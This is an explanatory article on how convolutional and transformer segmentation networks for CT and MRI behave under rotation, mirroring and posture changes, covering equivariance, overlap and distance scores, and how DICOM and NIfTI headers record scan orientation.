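# Testing medical image segmentation under rotation and other geometric transformations

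## Segmentation, scan orientation and overlap scores

In *Validation of a deep-learning segmentation model*, Chen, Platzer and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial tool that outlines organs on CT scans. Its brainstem outlines matched clinicians' outlines well when patients lay straight on their backs (an overlap score of about 0.9 out of 1) but barely overlapped them when patients lay on their left side (0.1 or less).

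Segmentation is the division of an image into labelled parts. A medical scan is stored as an array of numbers, one for each pixel of a flat image or each voxel (a small box of tissue) of a three-dimensional one. A segmentation network takes in this array and returns a mask for each structure it was trained to segment. The mask is the set of pixels or voxels that belong to that structure. A classification network, by contrast, returns one label for the whole image. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that takes in a CT volume and returns 21 masks, one per organ. The masks may overlap, since a voxel of the spinal cord also lies in the spinal canal. They also range in size from about 65 mm³ for the cochlea to about 1,400,000 mm³ for the brain, which matters for scoring.

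Segmentation errors have the most serious consequences in radiotherapy planning. Before treatment, clinicians outline the tumour and the healthy organs around it, called "organs at risk", so that the plan can limit the dose to each organ. An expert can take four hours or more to outline one head and neck case by hand, while the network of Nikolov and colleagues took under 30 seconds on average. *The impact of neck tilt* (Brooks, Harmsen and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic outlining as widely used in planning and compares seven tools with US regulatory clearance. Clinicians still review the outlines, but if they missed a misplaced brainstem mask, the plan would protect the wrong tissue.

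Masks are also used to measure the volume of a structure, which is the number of voxels in the mask multiplied by the volume of one voxel. *Deep learning automates bidimensional and volumetric tumor burden measurement from MRI*, a 2022 paper on glioblastoma, measures brain tumours this way before and after surgery. But volume is a poor check on the accuracy of a mask. *FastSurfer-HypVINN* (2023), a paper on outlining the hypothalamus and neighbouring structures in brain MRI, points out that two masks can have the same volume without sharing a single voxel.

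### Convolutional networks and the U-Net

Most segmentation networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new image, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the kernel. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier layers, combining edges into corners and corners into larger shapes. Training adjusts the weights, using many scans outlined by clinicians, until the network's masks are close to the clinicians' own.

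To label every pixel, a network needs a wide view to identify the organ and fine detail to locate its border, and a plain stack of layers tends to sacrifice one for the other. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) proposed the design that most later work follows, in which a contracting path and an expanding path form a U when drawn as a diagram. The contracting path repeatedly applies a pair of 3 × 3 convolutions and then keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height of the feature maps. The number of maps doubles at each of these steps. By the bottom of the path, each value summarises a large patch of the image. The expanding path enlarges the maps again in steps, and at each level it joins them to feature maps copied from the same level of the contracting path, which retain the fine detail. A last layer turns the 64 features at each pixel into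 a score for each class. Three-dimensional versions do the same with voxels.

Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, benchmarked newer architectures (transformers and Mamba models) against the older U-Net design for 3D medical segmentation. They found that convolutional U-Nets still gave state-of-the-art results when properly configured and scaled to modern hardware. So a weakness of convolutional U-Nets is probably a weakness of many tools now in hospitals. However, someone testing a commercial product often cannot confirm that it uses one. The vendors of the seven tools that Brooks and colleagues tested, for example, did not disclose their architectures.

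### How a scan comes to be turned, mirrored or bent

People speak loosely of a "rotated scan", and the phrase covers three situations with different causes and different cures.

Patients may lie or bend differently in the scanner. The patient position is usually head-first supine (on the back), but it can also be prone (face down) or decubitus (on one side). Diaz, Geiger and McKinley (2023), in *Leveraging SO(3)-steerable convolutions for pose-robust semantic segmentation in 3D medical data*, write that placement usually deviates from the average by up to about 20 degrees, with fetal imaging as the notable exception. Some treatment centres are also exceptions, because their proton or carbon-ion beam comes out of a fixed line and staff turn the patient to get the angle they want. A patient lying on the back can still be bent. Among the 35 patients of Brooks and colleagues, neck tilt ordinarily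 ranged from about 5 degrees of extension to 20 degrees of flexion, but one patient's neck was flexed by 66 degrees.

The scanner's imaging plane may have been tilted. An MRI operator can choose slices at almost any angle, and for the heart usually takes them perpendicular to its long axis. Some CT scanners can tilt their gantry so that the beam misses the eyes. In these cases, the organs sit at an unusual angle in the image array even though the patient is lying in the usual position.

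The file may also store the scan rotated or mirrored. Array orientation is the order and direction in which a scan's voxels are stored. The three axes can be arranged in six orders, and each axis can run in either direction, so the same scan can be stored in 48 ways, of which 24 are rotations and 24 are mirror images. The file header should describe the arrangement, and software can then reorder or flip the axes so that the network receives every scan in the same array orientation. This step, called reorientation, loses no information because each voxel keeps its value and only changes its place in the array.

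There is no such exact repair for differences in posture. Reordering axes can at most undo a quarter-turn of the patient. It can't correct angles that aren't multiples of 90 degrees, or changes that posture makes to the anatomy. Soft organs sag under gravity, and a strongly bent neck moves the parotid glands (the salivary glands in front of the ears) relative to the bones that normally mark their position.

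### Types of transformation

A transformation T sends each point x of the scan to a new point. Most transformations that matter in testing have the form x → Ax + t, where the matrix A rotates, flips or stretches the scan and the vector t shifts it.

| Transformation | Definition | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | x → Rx, where R preserves lengths and handedness (det R = 1) | A patient lies on the left side instead of the back: roughly a quarter-turn about the head-to-foot axis |
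| Reflection | x → Mx, where M preserves lengths and reverses handedness (det M = −1) | The file stores the left–right axis backwards, and the liver appears on the left |
| Scaling | x → sx, with one factor s > 0 for all directions | A child's head in place of an adult's, to a first approximation |
| Rigid | x → Rx + t: a rotation and a shift | The same head at a second visit, turned by a few degrees and lying further up the table |
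| Affine | x → Ax + t, with any invertible A, which adds stretching and shearing | Software stacks the slices of a leaning CT ring as if the ring had stood upright, and the head comes out slanted |
| Elastic | x → x + u(x), where the displacement u varies smoothly from place to place | The bladder fills between two scans and pushes its neighbours aside |

When a neck bends, the vertebrae tilt relative to each other, so a rigid transformation can't reproduce the change. An elastic deformation comes closer, but it also bends the bones unless it is constrained. Ronneberger and colleagues generated elastic deformations for training by drawing random displacements on a coarse 3 × 3 grid, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and interpolating smoothly between them. This is a form of augmentation, which adds transformed copies of training images, with the masks transformed to match.

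A 90-degree rotation maps a grid of cubic voxels exactly onto itself, but a 7-degree rotation puts the new grid points between the old ones, so software has to estimate their values from neighbouring voxels.

### Equivariance and invariance

If someone turns a scan by 30 degrees, the mask of the brainstem ought to turn by 30 degrees with it. Write x for the scan, f for the network and T for the transformation. The network is equivariant under T if

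$$f(Tx) = T f(x)$$

for every scan x. In words: transform the scan and then segment it, or segment it and then transform the mask, and the result is the same. Invariance is the different property f(Tx) = f(x), where the output does not change at all. A network that answers only whether a scan contains a tumour should be invariant under rotation, since the answer is the same whichever way up the head is. In a segmentation network invariance would be a fault: the organ would move and its mask would stay behind. Diaz and colleagues make the same distinction, but the literature is not always careful about it. Ronneberger and colleagues, for example, write of teaching their network "shift and rotation invariance", where the property they want from the masks is equivariance. The two properties do meet in measurement. If a mask turns with the scan, the volume computed from it stays the same.

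Convolution is equivariant under shifts because it applies the same kernel at every position. It is not inherently equivariant under rotation, and according to *PreCM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), most convolutional segmentation networks lack rotation equivariance.

Reflection needs more care, because some labels name a side. In a mirrored head, the left parotid gland looks just like a right one, and without a correct header the swap can't be detected from the gland's shape. The equation applies unchanged to a single label such as "brainstem", but for paired organs the tester has to decide whether T also swaps the names "left" and "right", and state the choice.

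The equation is also limited because it compares the network only with itself, so a network that returned an empty mask for every scan would satisfy it perfectly. Checking whether a mask is right requires an outside standard.

### Overlap and distance scores

That standard is the reference contour, an outline that clinicians have usually drawn or corrected. It is not beyond dispute, since experts disagree about borders. For their test scans Nikolov and colleagues had one radiographer draw the outlines, and a second radiographer and then a radiation oncologist arbitrate them. Given a reference mask A and a network's mask B, the two common overlap scores are

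$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}.$$

IoU stands for intersection over union, and some papers call it the Jaccard index. IoU and the Dice score both run from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical masks), but they can differ for the same pair of masks. If two masks have 100 pixels each and share 80, together they cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 pixels. The IoU is then 80/120 = 0.67, while the Dice score is (2 × 80)/(100 + 100) = 0.80. Comparing one paper's IoU directly with another's Dice score is therefore misleading.

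The arithmetic does not really support the glioblastoma paper's argument that IoU penalises single bad segmentations more than Dice does and so leans towards worst-case performance. IoU is lower than Dice everywhere between 0 and 1, but it drops fastest near the top of the scale. A fall in Dice from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers IoU by 0.18, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.06. Two scans with Dice scores of 1.0 and 0.6 have the same mean Dice as two scans with 0.8 each, but a higher mean IoU (0.71 against 0.67). The formula for converting between Dice and IoU therefore works for individual scans but not for averages.

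Overlap scores have a known weakness with size. Let a network draw a square organ one pixel too small on every side. If the organ is 10 pixels wide, the Dice score is 0.78; if it is 100 pixels wide, 0.98. The border error is identical. Nikolov and colleagues introduced the surface Dice for this reason, with the clinician who must correct the outline in mind. It is the share of the two outlines' surfaces that lie within a tolerance τ of each other:

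$$\text{Surface Dice} = \frac{|S_A \text{ within } \tau \text{ of } S_B| + |S_B \text{ within } \tau \text{ of } S_A|}{|S_A| + |S_B|}$$

where S_A and S_B are the surfaces of the two masks. A value of 0.95 means that about 5% of the surface needs redrawing. With pixels of 1 mm and a tolerance of 2 mm, both squares above score 1. The tolerance is therefore part of the result. Nikolov and colleagues set a separate one for each organ from the distances between different oncologists' outlines; many later studies simply use 2 mm. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a consensus guideline on choosing such scores, lists the surface Dice under another name, normalized surface distance.

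Neither kind of Dice score can tell a near miss from a distant one. A small mask that lies wholly outside the organ gets a Dice score of 0, whether it is 5 mm away or 50. The Hausdorff distance fills this gap. For every point on one surface, find the distance to the nearest point on the other; do the same in the opposite direction; the largest distance found is the Hausdorff distance. Since a single stray voxel can determine it, most studies report HD95, which replaces the largest distance in each direction by the 95th percentile and then takes the larger of the two:

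$$\text{HD95} = \max\big(P_{95}\{d(a, S_B) : a \in S_A\},\; P_{95}\{d(b, S_A) : b \in S_B\}\big).$$

It is in millimetres, and lower is better.

*LHU-Net* (2024) and many other papers use this definition, but software tools vary. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024) examined 11 open-source tools in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* and found that some pool the distances from both directions before taking the percentile, while one, Plastimatch, averages the two directional percentiles. On 1,559 pairs of head and neck masks with 1 mm voxels, Plastimatch's HD95 was on average only 1.8 mm below that of the reference implementation, but for one pair it was 115 mm below. Surface Dice also varies, because some tools count surface points and others weight them by area. Distance scores are therefore hard to compare unless they are reported with the name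 and version of the software used.

The tools also differ in how they handle empty masks, which occur whenever a network fails to find an organ. The distance to a missing surface is undefined, so most tools return an error, an infinite value or "not a number". The package seg-metrics instead returns a Hausdorff distance of 0, the same value as for a perfect match.

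## Why a network trained on one orientation can fail on another

A convolutional network always applies its kernels in the same orientation. If the training scans all share one orientation, the network learns kernels that suit it. The architecture does not ensure that those kernels work equally well on a rotated scan.

### Convolution under shifts and turns

Write (k ∗ x)(p) for the value that a kernel k produces at position p of a scan x:

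$$(k * x)(p) = \sum_q k(q)\, x(p + q),$$

where q runs over the cells of the kernel, counted from its centre. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, derive how this operation behaves when the scan moves. Let T shift the scan by t, so that (Tx)(p) = x(p − t). Then

$$(k * Tx)(p) = \sum_q k(q)\, x(p + q - t) = (k * x)(p - t).$$

The feature map shifts by the same amount as the scan, whatever the kernel. Now let R turn the scan by 90 degrees, so that (Rx)(p) = x(R⁻¹p). Substituting q = Rq′ gives

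$$(k * Rx)(p) = \sum_{q'} k(Rq')\, x(R^{-1}p + q'), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k * (Rx) = R\big((R^{-1}k) * x\big).$$

Applying a kernel k to a scan x rotated by R gives the same feature map as applying the kernel rotated the opposite way to the original scan, then rotating the result by R. Equivariance would require this feature map to equal R(k ∗ x), the rotated feature map of the original scan. The two are equal for every scan only if R leaves the kernel unchanged.

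Most useful kernels do change. Take one that detects vertical edges, and apply it to a patch with a vertical edge from 0 to 1 and to the same patch after a quarter-turn:

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{edge} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{turned edge} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

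On the vertical edge, each row contributes 1 and the sum is 3. On the turned edge, the −1 and the 1 in each row multiply equal values and cancel, so the sum is 0. The edge is just as sharp, but this feature map no longer detects it. After a half-turn the sum is −3, which many networks replace with zero before the next layer.

Smaller rotations weaken the response less. If the brightness rises steadily across the patch instead of jumping, the response of this kernel is proportional to the cosine of the rotation angle, so a 20-degree rotation reduces it by 6% and a 45-degree rotation by 29%. A deep network combines thousands of such responses, so the quality of its masks does not necessarily follow the same curve.

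If a quarter-turn leaves a 3 × 3 kernel unchanged, its four corner values must be equal, and so must the four values at the middle of its sides. The kernel then has only three free values instead of nine, and it responds the same way to vertical and horizontal edges. Networks designed to be equivariant therefore use methods other than symmetric kernels, which a later section describes.

The derivation shows only that equivariance to rotation is not guaranteed. Training can still produce rotated copies of the same kernel, such as one for vertical edges and another for horizontal ones. Cohen and Welling point out that the stack of feature maps is then equivariant as a whole, although no single map is, because the maps exchange roles after a quarter-turn. Later layers would have to treat the exchanged maps alike, which ordinary training on upright scans does little to encourage. Still, some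 equivariance seems to emerge by itself. Cohen and Welling cite a 2015 finding by Lenc and Vedaldi that AlexNet, a classifier trained on everyday photographs, had learned features equivariant to flips, scaling and rotation. Testing is needed to find out how much equivariance a given medical network has learned. Diaz and colleagues add that a small training set may not represent the full range of poses seen in clinical practice.

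### Pooling and upsampling disturb even shifts

The guarantee for shifts holds for a single convolution, and a U-Net contains other operations. Its contracting path keeps only the largest value in each block of pixels (pooling), and the blocks stay where they are when the scan moves. A row of eight pixels is enough to see the effect. Suppose a bright structure two pixels wide lies at positions 3 and 4:

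| | Row of pixels | After pooling in pairs | After enlarging again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Shifted by two pixels | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 |

Shifting the image by one pixel doubles the width of the structure after pooling, while shifting it by two pixels moves the structure without changing its width. After four pooling steps, only shifts by multiples of 16 pixels are sure to change nothing but the position.

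The expanding path does not repair this. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2021) describes upsampling with a stride of 2 as writing each value to an even-numbered position and filling the gaps with zeros, which later weights smooth over. A shift by one step in the small map becomes a shift by two in the large one, so odd shifts can't occur. Blurring the maps before downsampling (anti-aliasing) reduces the error, but Chaman and Dokmanić show that blurring can't remove it.

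They tested the reconstruction of knee MRI images, not segmentation. With an ordinary U-Net, the average error from shifting was tiny, but in the worst case a shift changed an image's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of fidelity, by 4.03 decibels. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports that redesigned sampling layers reached 100% consistency under shifts in segmentation of everyday photographs, 3.3 percentage points above the baselines. So pooling probably accounts for ragged borders and small changes between repeat scans, rather than for a mask that misses the brainstem.

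*Improved Vessel Segmentation with Symmetric Rotation-Equivariant U-Net* (2025) notes that trainable upsampling with a stride above 1 breaks rotation equivariance, even when the rest of the network is equivariant, because the kernel is applied at different positions after rotation.

### How networks learn where organs lie

A convolutional network can use the borders of an image to tell left from right, even though convolution treats all positions alike. A 3 × 3 kernel centred on a border pixel extends beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing cells with zeros (zero padding). Suppose the edge kernel described above is applied to a blank image in which every pixel is 1. It gives 0 in the interior. At the left border, it covers a column of zeros followed by ones and gives 3, and at the right border it gives −3. The feature map therefore marks the two sides with opposite signs. Each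 further layer carries these marks inward, in larger steps after every pooling.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks trained to classify photographs and trained one small extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the feature maps. The predictions had a rank correlation with the true positions of 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for the deeper ResNet-152. The same layer applied directly to the photographs reached 0.01. Completely black images gave 0.75 and 0.99, so the information can't have come from the picture. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38.

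They also trained VGG16 to segment photographs, and the mean IoU was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. That gap is weaker evidence that position helps, because removing the padding also shrinks the feature maps and discards detail near the edges. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that border effects occur in all regions of the image and that whether they help depends on the task.

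Ankenbrand, Shainberg and colleagues give an early medical example in *Sensitivity analysis for interpretation of machine learning based segmentation models* (2021). Their software library, misas, transforms an image in steps, transforms the reference mask to match, and scores the network's output each time. One network they examined, fine-tuned on only 90 images from four people, outlines the heart in cross-sectional MRI, where the heart normally appears on the right of the image. When they rotated an image by 180 degrees, the heart moved to the left, but the network still tended to place its mask on the right.

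misas' *Case Study*, the notebook that accompanies the library, scores one validation image under all eight combinations of flips and quarter-turns. The Dice score for the left ventricle was between 0.63 and 0.78 in four of them and exactly 0 in the other four. In horizontally flipped images the heart was "never properly segmented", which the notebook takes as a strong indication that the network had learned location. A flip by itself doesn't establish this, because it also mirrors the shape of the heart and so changes the response of every direction-sensitive kernel. The masks on the side that the heart had left are better evidence. Cropping did little harm as long as the whole heart stayed in view, so the side seems to have mattered more than the exact distance to the border.

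The notebook also reports stable masks for rotations between −40 and 80 degrees. That range comes from a single image and a network trained on very little data, so it does not show how much rotation cardiac networks in general can tolerate.

The other network in the paper was trained on heart scans from the UK Biobank, a large research collection. It performed poorly on a public dataset until Ankenbrand and colleagues rotated the images by 90 degrees, because the two collections used file formats that store the axes differently. Its Dice scores also depended on image size. They were stable for images about 120 to 320 pixels wide and fell to 0 below 100 and above 500.

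*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) links learned position to how people assemble datasets. The researchers trained a standard U-Net on photographs of skin lesions, in which the lesion is nearly always near the centre. The network outlined central lesions well, but its Dice score declined towards the edge of the image, where it labelled almost everything as background. When they trained the same design on randomly chosen quarters of the images, so that lesions appeared anywhere, the decline disappeared. They attribute the fault to zero padding combined with centred lesions. Because they changed only the cropping, the experiment is stronger evidence for the bias than for padding's role in it.

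Turning an image about its centre leaves a centred lesion in place, so a rotation sweep (the same scans turned through a series of angles) would miss the fault that Lin and colleagues found. Shifting the images would reveal it. If an organ lies off-centre, rotation also changes its position, so a drop in the score combines the effects of orientation and position.

Many 3D networks process a scan in overlapping patches, so padding at the border is a weaker clue to position in the body unless the patch covers most of the scan. But neighbouring organs are still visible within a patch, and direction-sensitive kernels learn their arrangement in the orientation of the training scans.

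#### Position embeddings in transformers

A transformer divides the image into small patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and relates all tokens to each other. This operation does not depend on where a token came from, so designers supply the position separately, as a position embedding. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) lists the main types. Absolute embeddings give each place in the image its own vector, fixed or learned. Relative embeddings encode the offset between two tokens. Rotary embeddings rotate each token's internal vectors by an amount that depends on the token's position, so the comparison of two tokens also depends on their offset.

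Lin and colleagues left open whether position embeddings could teach a transformer the same centre bias. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found that position information was available inside an image classifier with both absolute and rotary embeddings. At the fourth block, a probe (a small model trained to read a token's exact position from the network's internal values) was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 4.1% without the absolute embedding and 0.8% without either, where chance is 0.5%. The experiment used a classifier of ordinary images, so it does not show how strongly a medical segmentation network would rely on position.

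Recent medical transformers favour rotary embeddings. *Primus* (2025) and *RoMedFormer* (2025) both adopt them because absolute positions become ambiguous when software feeds a large scan to the network patch by patch. The rotation in these embeddings happens inside the network and does not protect it against a rotated scan. After a quarter-turn, an offset of "two patches to the left" becomes "two patches up", and a network trained on upright scans has learned what the first offset means for a kidney and a spine, but not the second.

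#### Localisation before segmentation

Some tools use a localisation stage to estimate a box around the organ, crop the scan to that box, and then segment the organ with a second network. If the box misses the organ, the second network can't recover it, even if it could have segmented the rotated organ. A box of fixed size can also cut off part of an organ when it is in the right place. A rectangular structure 100 mm long and 40 mm wide fits a box of those dimensions when upright, but at 45 degrees it needs a box of 99 by 99 mm. The final mask alone doesn't show which stage failed, so it helps to inspect the crop where the tool makes it available.

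nnU-Net, a widely used package that configures U-Nets automatically, has a milder dependence. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) describes the package's cascade, in which one network segments the scan at low resolution and passes its masks to another that works at full resolution. During training, the package randomly alters those masks, which should make the full-resolution network less dependent on them.

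### Structures with and without a preferred direction

Whether a network should learn orientation depends on the labels. Any dependence on orientation is a defect if the structure keeps its label when rotated. A retinal vessel is a vessel whichever way it runs, and *Improved Vessel Segmentation with Symmetric Rotation-Equivariant U-Net* treats vessel segmentation as a task in which direction should not matter. Tissue slides are an even clearer case, since the section can lie on the glass at any angle. *Dense Steerable Filter CNNs for Exploiting Rotational Symmetry in Histology Images* (2020) builds on that symmetry. Many lesions also keep their label when rotated, as long as the label is only "lesion" and does not name the organ or side.

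Paired organs are different, because the label includes the side. The effect is clearest when a network trains on mirrored images, a common augmentation that nnU-Net applies along all axes by default. If a scan is mirrored from left to right and the label names stay the same, the right kidney appears where the left one was but is still labeled "right". A network can detect the mirroring because the liver is also on the wrong side. If the body were perfectly symmetric, the original and mirrored scans would look identical but have opposite labels, and no network could do better than guess the side.

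The left and right sides of the jaw look nearly alike. In *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation*, Isensee, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) trained nnU-Net to label individual teeth, jaw bones and other structures in cone-beam CT, a type of 3D X-ray used in dentistry. When they switched off left–right mirroring, the mean Dice score rose from 0.74 to 0.91 on the 63 scans with a full field of view, and from 0.82 to 0.86 on all 480. Switching off mirroring along the other two axes as well lowered the score on the 63 scans from 0.91 to 0.89. They infer that the anatomy offers enough cues for the network to learn from images mirrored top to bottom or front to back. A simpler explanation may be that these two operations leave the left side of the array on the left, so the network can still name teeth by their side of the array.

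Isensee and colleagues write that left–right mirroring usually does no harm elsewhere in the body, because the organs' positions show which side is which. But *TotalSegmentator* (2022), which segments 104 structures in CT, and *TotalSegmentator MRI* (2024) both dropped mirroring because their networks could not properly distinguish left structures from right ones. The training code of *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) applies random flips and quarter-turns by default but skips them for AMOS, a collection of abdominal scans whose labels include the left and right kidneys.

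All these gains apply to scans in the usual orientation. A network that labels teeth or kidneys by their side of the array will probably swap the labels if the file is mirrored, even though the masks may look perfect. Methods that assign sides after segmentation have the same weakness. *Extending nnU-Net is all you need* (2022) uses the position of each piece in the image to correct kidneys that the network has labelled partly left and partly right. *Automatic segmentation of Organs at Risk in Head and Neck cancer patients* (2024) trains on both organs of a pair as one label and then separates them by the positions of their voxels. Both methods are sensible if the array orientation is right, but they consistently assign the wrong side if the file is mirrored.

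In principle, rotation destroys less information than reflection. A rotated body keeps its handedness, so the direction of the head and the front of the chest still determine which side is left. A network with a wide enough view could use those landmarks at any angle. A network that receives only a small patch around one kidney may have no landmark in view, in which case the orientation of the array is the best available evidence of which side is left. Discarding that evidence to make the network robust to rotation can reduce accuracy on ordinary scans.

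### Why a prone patient is not a supine patient turned over

Rotating a supine scan by 180 degrees about the head-to-foot axis needs no interpolation, but it does not reproduce a prone scan because it also rotates the effect of gravity on the tissue. Gravity pulls a supine patient's soft tissue towards the spine, and the tissue stays pressed towards the spine in the rotated copy, even though the spine is now on top. In a real prone patient, the tissue sinks towards the chest and abdominal wall.

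When a patient lies prone instead of supine, the table flattens the belly instead of the back, and the breasts and abdominal organs change shape and position. Gas in the stomach and bowel rises, so it collects near the front of a supine patient and near the back of a prone one, while free fluid sinks to the opposite side. The spine and pelvis change shape much less, although the curve of the back and neck can vary with the support beneath them.

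If x is the supine scan, the prone scan is roughly R(Dx), where D is the deformation from the change in posture and R is the half-turn. Rotating the supine scan gives only Rx. A network could be perfectly equivariant under rotation and still fail on the prone scan because of D. Only scans of patients who lay prone, such as those Chen and colleagues used in the experiment described later, test both effects together.

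## Checking the orientation recorded with the scan

Software can exactly undo the half-turn between a supine and a prone scan if the file header describes it correctly. If the header is wrong, the network may receive an upside-down image of the body, and the resulting failure looks like a weakness of the network. Testers therefore have to check the header before they interpret a low score.

### How DICOM and NIfTI files record orientation

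Scanners save their images in DICOM, the standard format in hospitals, often with one file per slice. Three of its fields matter here.

The DICOM attribute Patient Position holds a short code for how the patient lay relative to the machine. HFS means head-first supine, HFP head-first prone, FFS feet-first supine, and HFDL head-first with the left side down. Under NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2019e* (2019), the code is only an annotation and does not give the exact geometry. A patient lying 20 degrees off straight gets the same code as one lying straight. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026a* (2026) also has a module for the patient's orientation relative to gravity and to the gantry.

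The geometry is in the other two fields. Image Orientation (Patient) contains six numbers: a unit vector X for the direction of the image rows and a unit vector Y for the columns. Image Position (Patient) gives the location S of the centre of the first voxel, in millimetres. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024) combines them with the pixel spacings Δi and Δj to locate the pixel in column i and row j:

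$$P = S + X\,\Delta_i\, i + Y\,\Delta_j\, j.$$

The x-axis points to the patient's left, the y-axis to the back (posterior) and the z-axis to the head (superior), hence the abbreviation LPS. These axes are fixed to the patient, not the room. In the usual picture of a head-first supine patient, the rows run toward the patient's left, X = (1, 0, 0), and the columns run toward the back, Y = (0, 1, 0). If the patient lies prone and the scanner keeps the table at the bottom of the picture, both vectors change sign. Software can then turn the picture the right way up using only these six numbers.

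A scanner normally derives the patient's axes from the position the operator selected, not from the body itself. The header therefore records a tilt of the imaging plane, but not whether the patient was lying crookedly on the table.

Researchers mostly convert scans to NIfTI, a format common in training sets that keeps a whole volume in one file. It replaces the separate DICOM fields with an affine matrix, which converts voxel indices (i, j, k) into positions in millimetres. The format's specification, NIfTI (2004), defines the axes as pointing to the patient's right, front (anterior) and head (superior), a convention called RAS.

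A NIfTI header can hold two such matrices. The qform combines a rotation, the voxel sizes and a shift, and usually holds the scanner's coordinates. The sform can be any affine matrix and often places the scan in a standard space, such as a brain atlas. As neurolabusc's *Converting Voxels to World Space* points out, the two matrices need not be identical, so programs that use different ones can orient the same file differently. If the codes for both matrices are zero, the file gives voxel sizes but no orientation.

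Conversion from DICOM can also get the orientation wrong. DICOM describes flat images, so the converter has to infer the slice direction, usually by comparing the positions of successive slices. According to the NIfTI specification, this "occasionally fails", for reasons its author did not understand. If the direction is wrong, the converted scan shows a mirror image of the body with its head at the wrong end.

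### One affine matrix worked by hand

NiBabel's *Image voxel orientation*, part of the manual for a Python library that reads these files, prints the matrix of a real scan:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ z \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.97 & -0.36 \\ 0 & 0.32 & 2.17 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} i \\ j \\ k \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 117.86 \\ -35.72 \\ -7.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

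Each column gives the displacement for a step of one voxel along one array axis. A step along i moves 2 mm to the patient's left, because its x entry is negative and x increases towards the right. A step along j moves 1.97 mm forward and 0.32 mm up, and a step along k moves 2.17 mm up and 0.36 mm back. The array orientation is therefore roughly left, anterior, superior (LAS), with the imaging plane tilted by arctan(0.32/1.97), or about 9 degrees.

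Take the voxel (10, 20, 5). Its position is

- x = −2 × 10 + 117.86 = 97.86
- y = 1.97 × 20 − 0.36 × 5 − 35.72 = 1.88
- z = 0.32 × 20 + 2.17 × 5 − 7.25 = 10.00

so it lies about 98 mm to the right of the origin.

If the network was trained on RAS arrays, the first axis has to be reversed. It has 128 voxels, so the new index is i′ = 127 − i, and x = −2(127 − i′) + 117.86 = 2i′ − 136.14. NiBabel's own function gives the same offset. The voxel's index is now (117, 20, 5), but its position in the patient is unchanged, with x = 2 × 117 − 136.14 = 97.86. The other two columns have not changed, so the 9-degree tilt remains.

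In DICOM's LPS axes, the same point is (−97.86, −1.88, 10.00). 3D Slicer's *Coordinate systems*, from the manual of a widely used image viewer, treats LPS and RAS as equally logical and says one only has to know which applies. A program that copies the DICOM coordinates into a NIfTI file without changing the signs moves the point to the patient's left side and swaps front and back. Reversing two axes produces a half-turn about the head-to-foot axis, not a mirror image, so the liver appears on the left and the spine appears at the front, which a reviewer would almost certainly notice.

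Confusion with ANALYZE 7.5, an older format that NIfTI replaced, is harder to spot. ANALYZE axes point left, forward and up, so they differ from RAS only in the left-right direction. Mixing up the two formats therefore swaps the body's left and right, and a mirrored head scan may look normal.

### Reorienting the scan and returning the mask

The procedure has four steps:

1. Read the array orientation from the header, and find out from the developer or the training files which array orientation the network trained on.
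2. Reorder and flip the axes to match, and update the affine matrix.
3. Segment the scan.
4. Apply the reverse reordering to the mask, save it with the original scan's matrix, and overlay it on the original scan.

A correct mask can end up in the wrong place if it isn't returned to the scan's original orientation. NiBabel has a function that computes the matrix for reversing the reorientation, and MeVisLab, a platform for building imaging software, has a module that restores the orientation of a reference image.

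Quarter-turns and flips only move voxels, but an oblique rotation needs interpolation, which blurs the image. For example, sampling the row 0 0 100 0 0 halfway between neighbouring voxels by averaging them gives 0 50 50 0. Shifting halfway back in the same way gives 25 50 25 where the row originally held 0 100 0. The peak is back in its original position at half its original height, and no later step can recover whether the original was one bright voxel or three dimmer ones.

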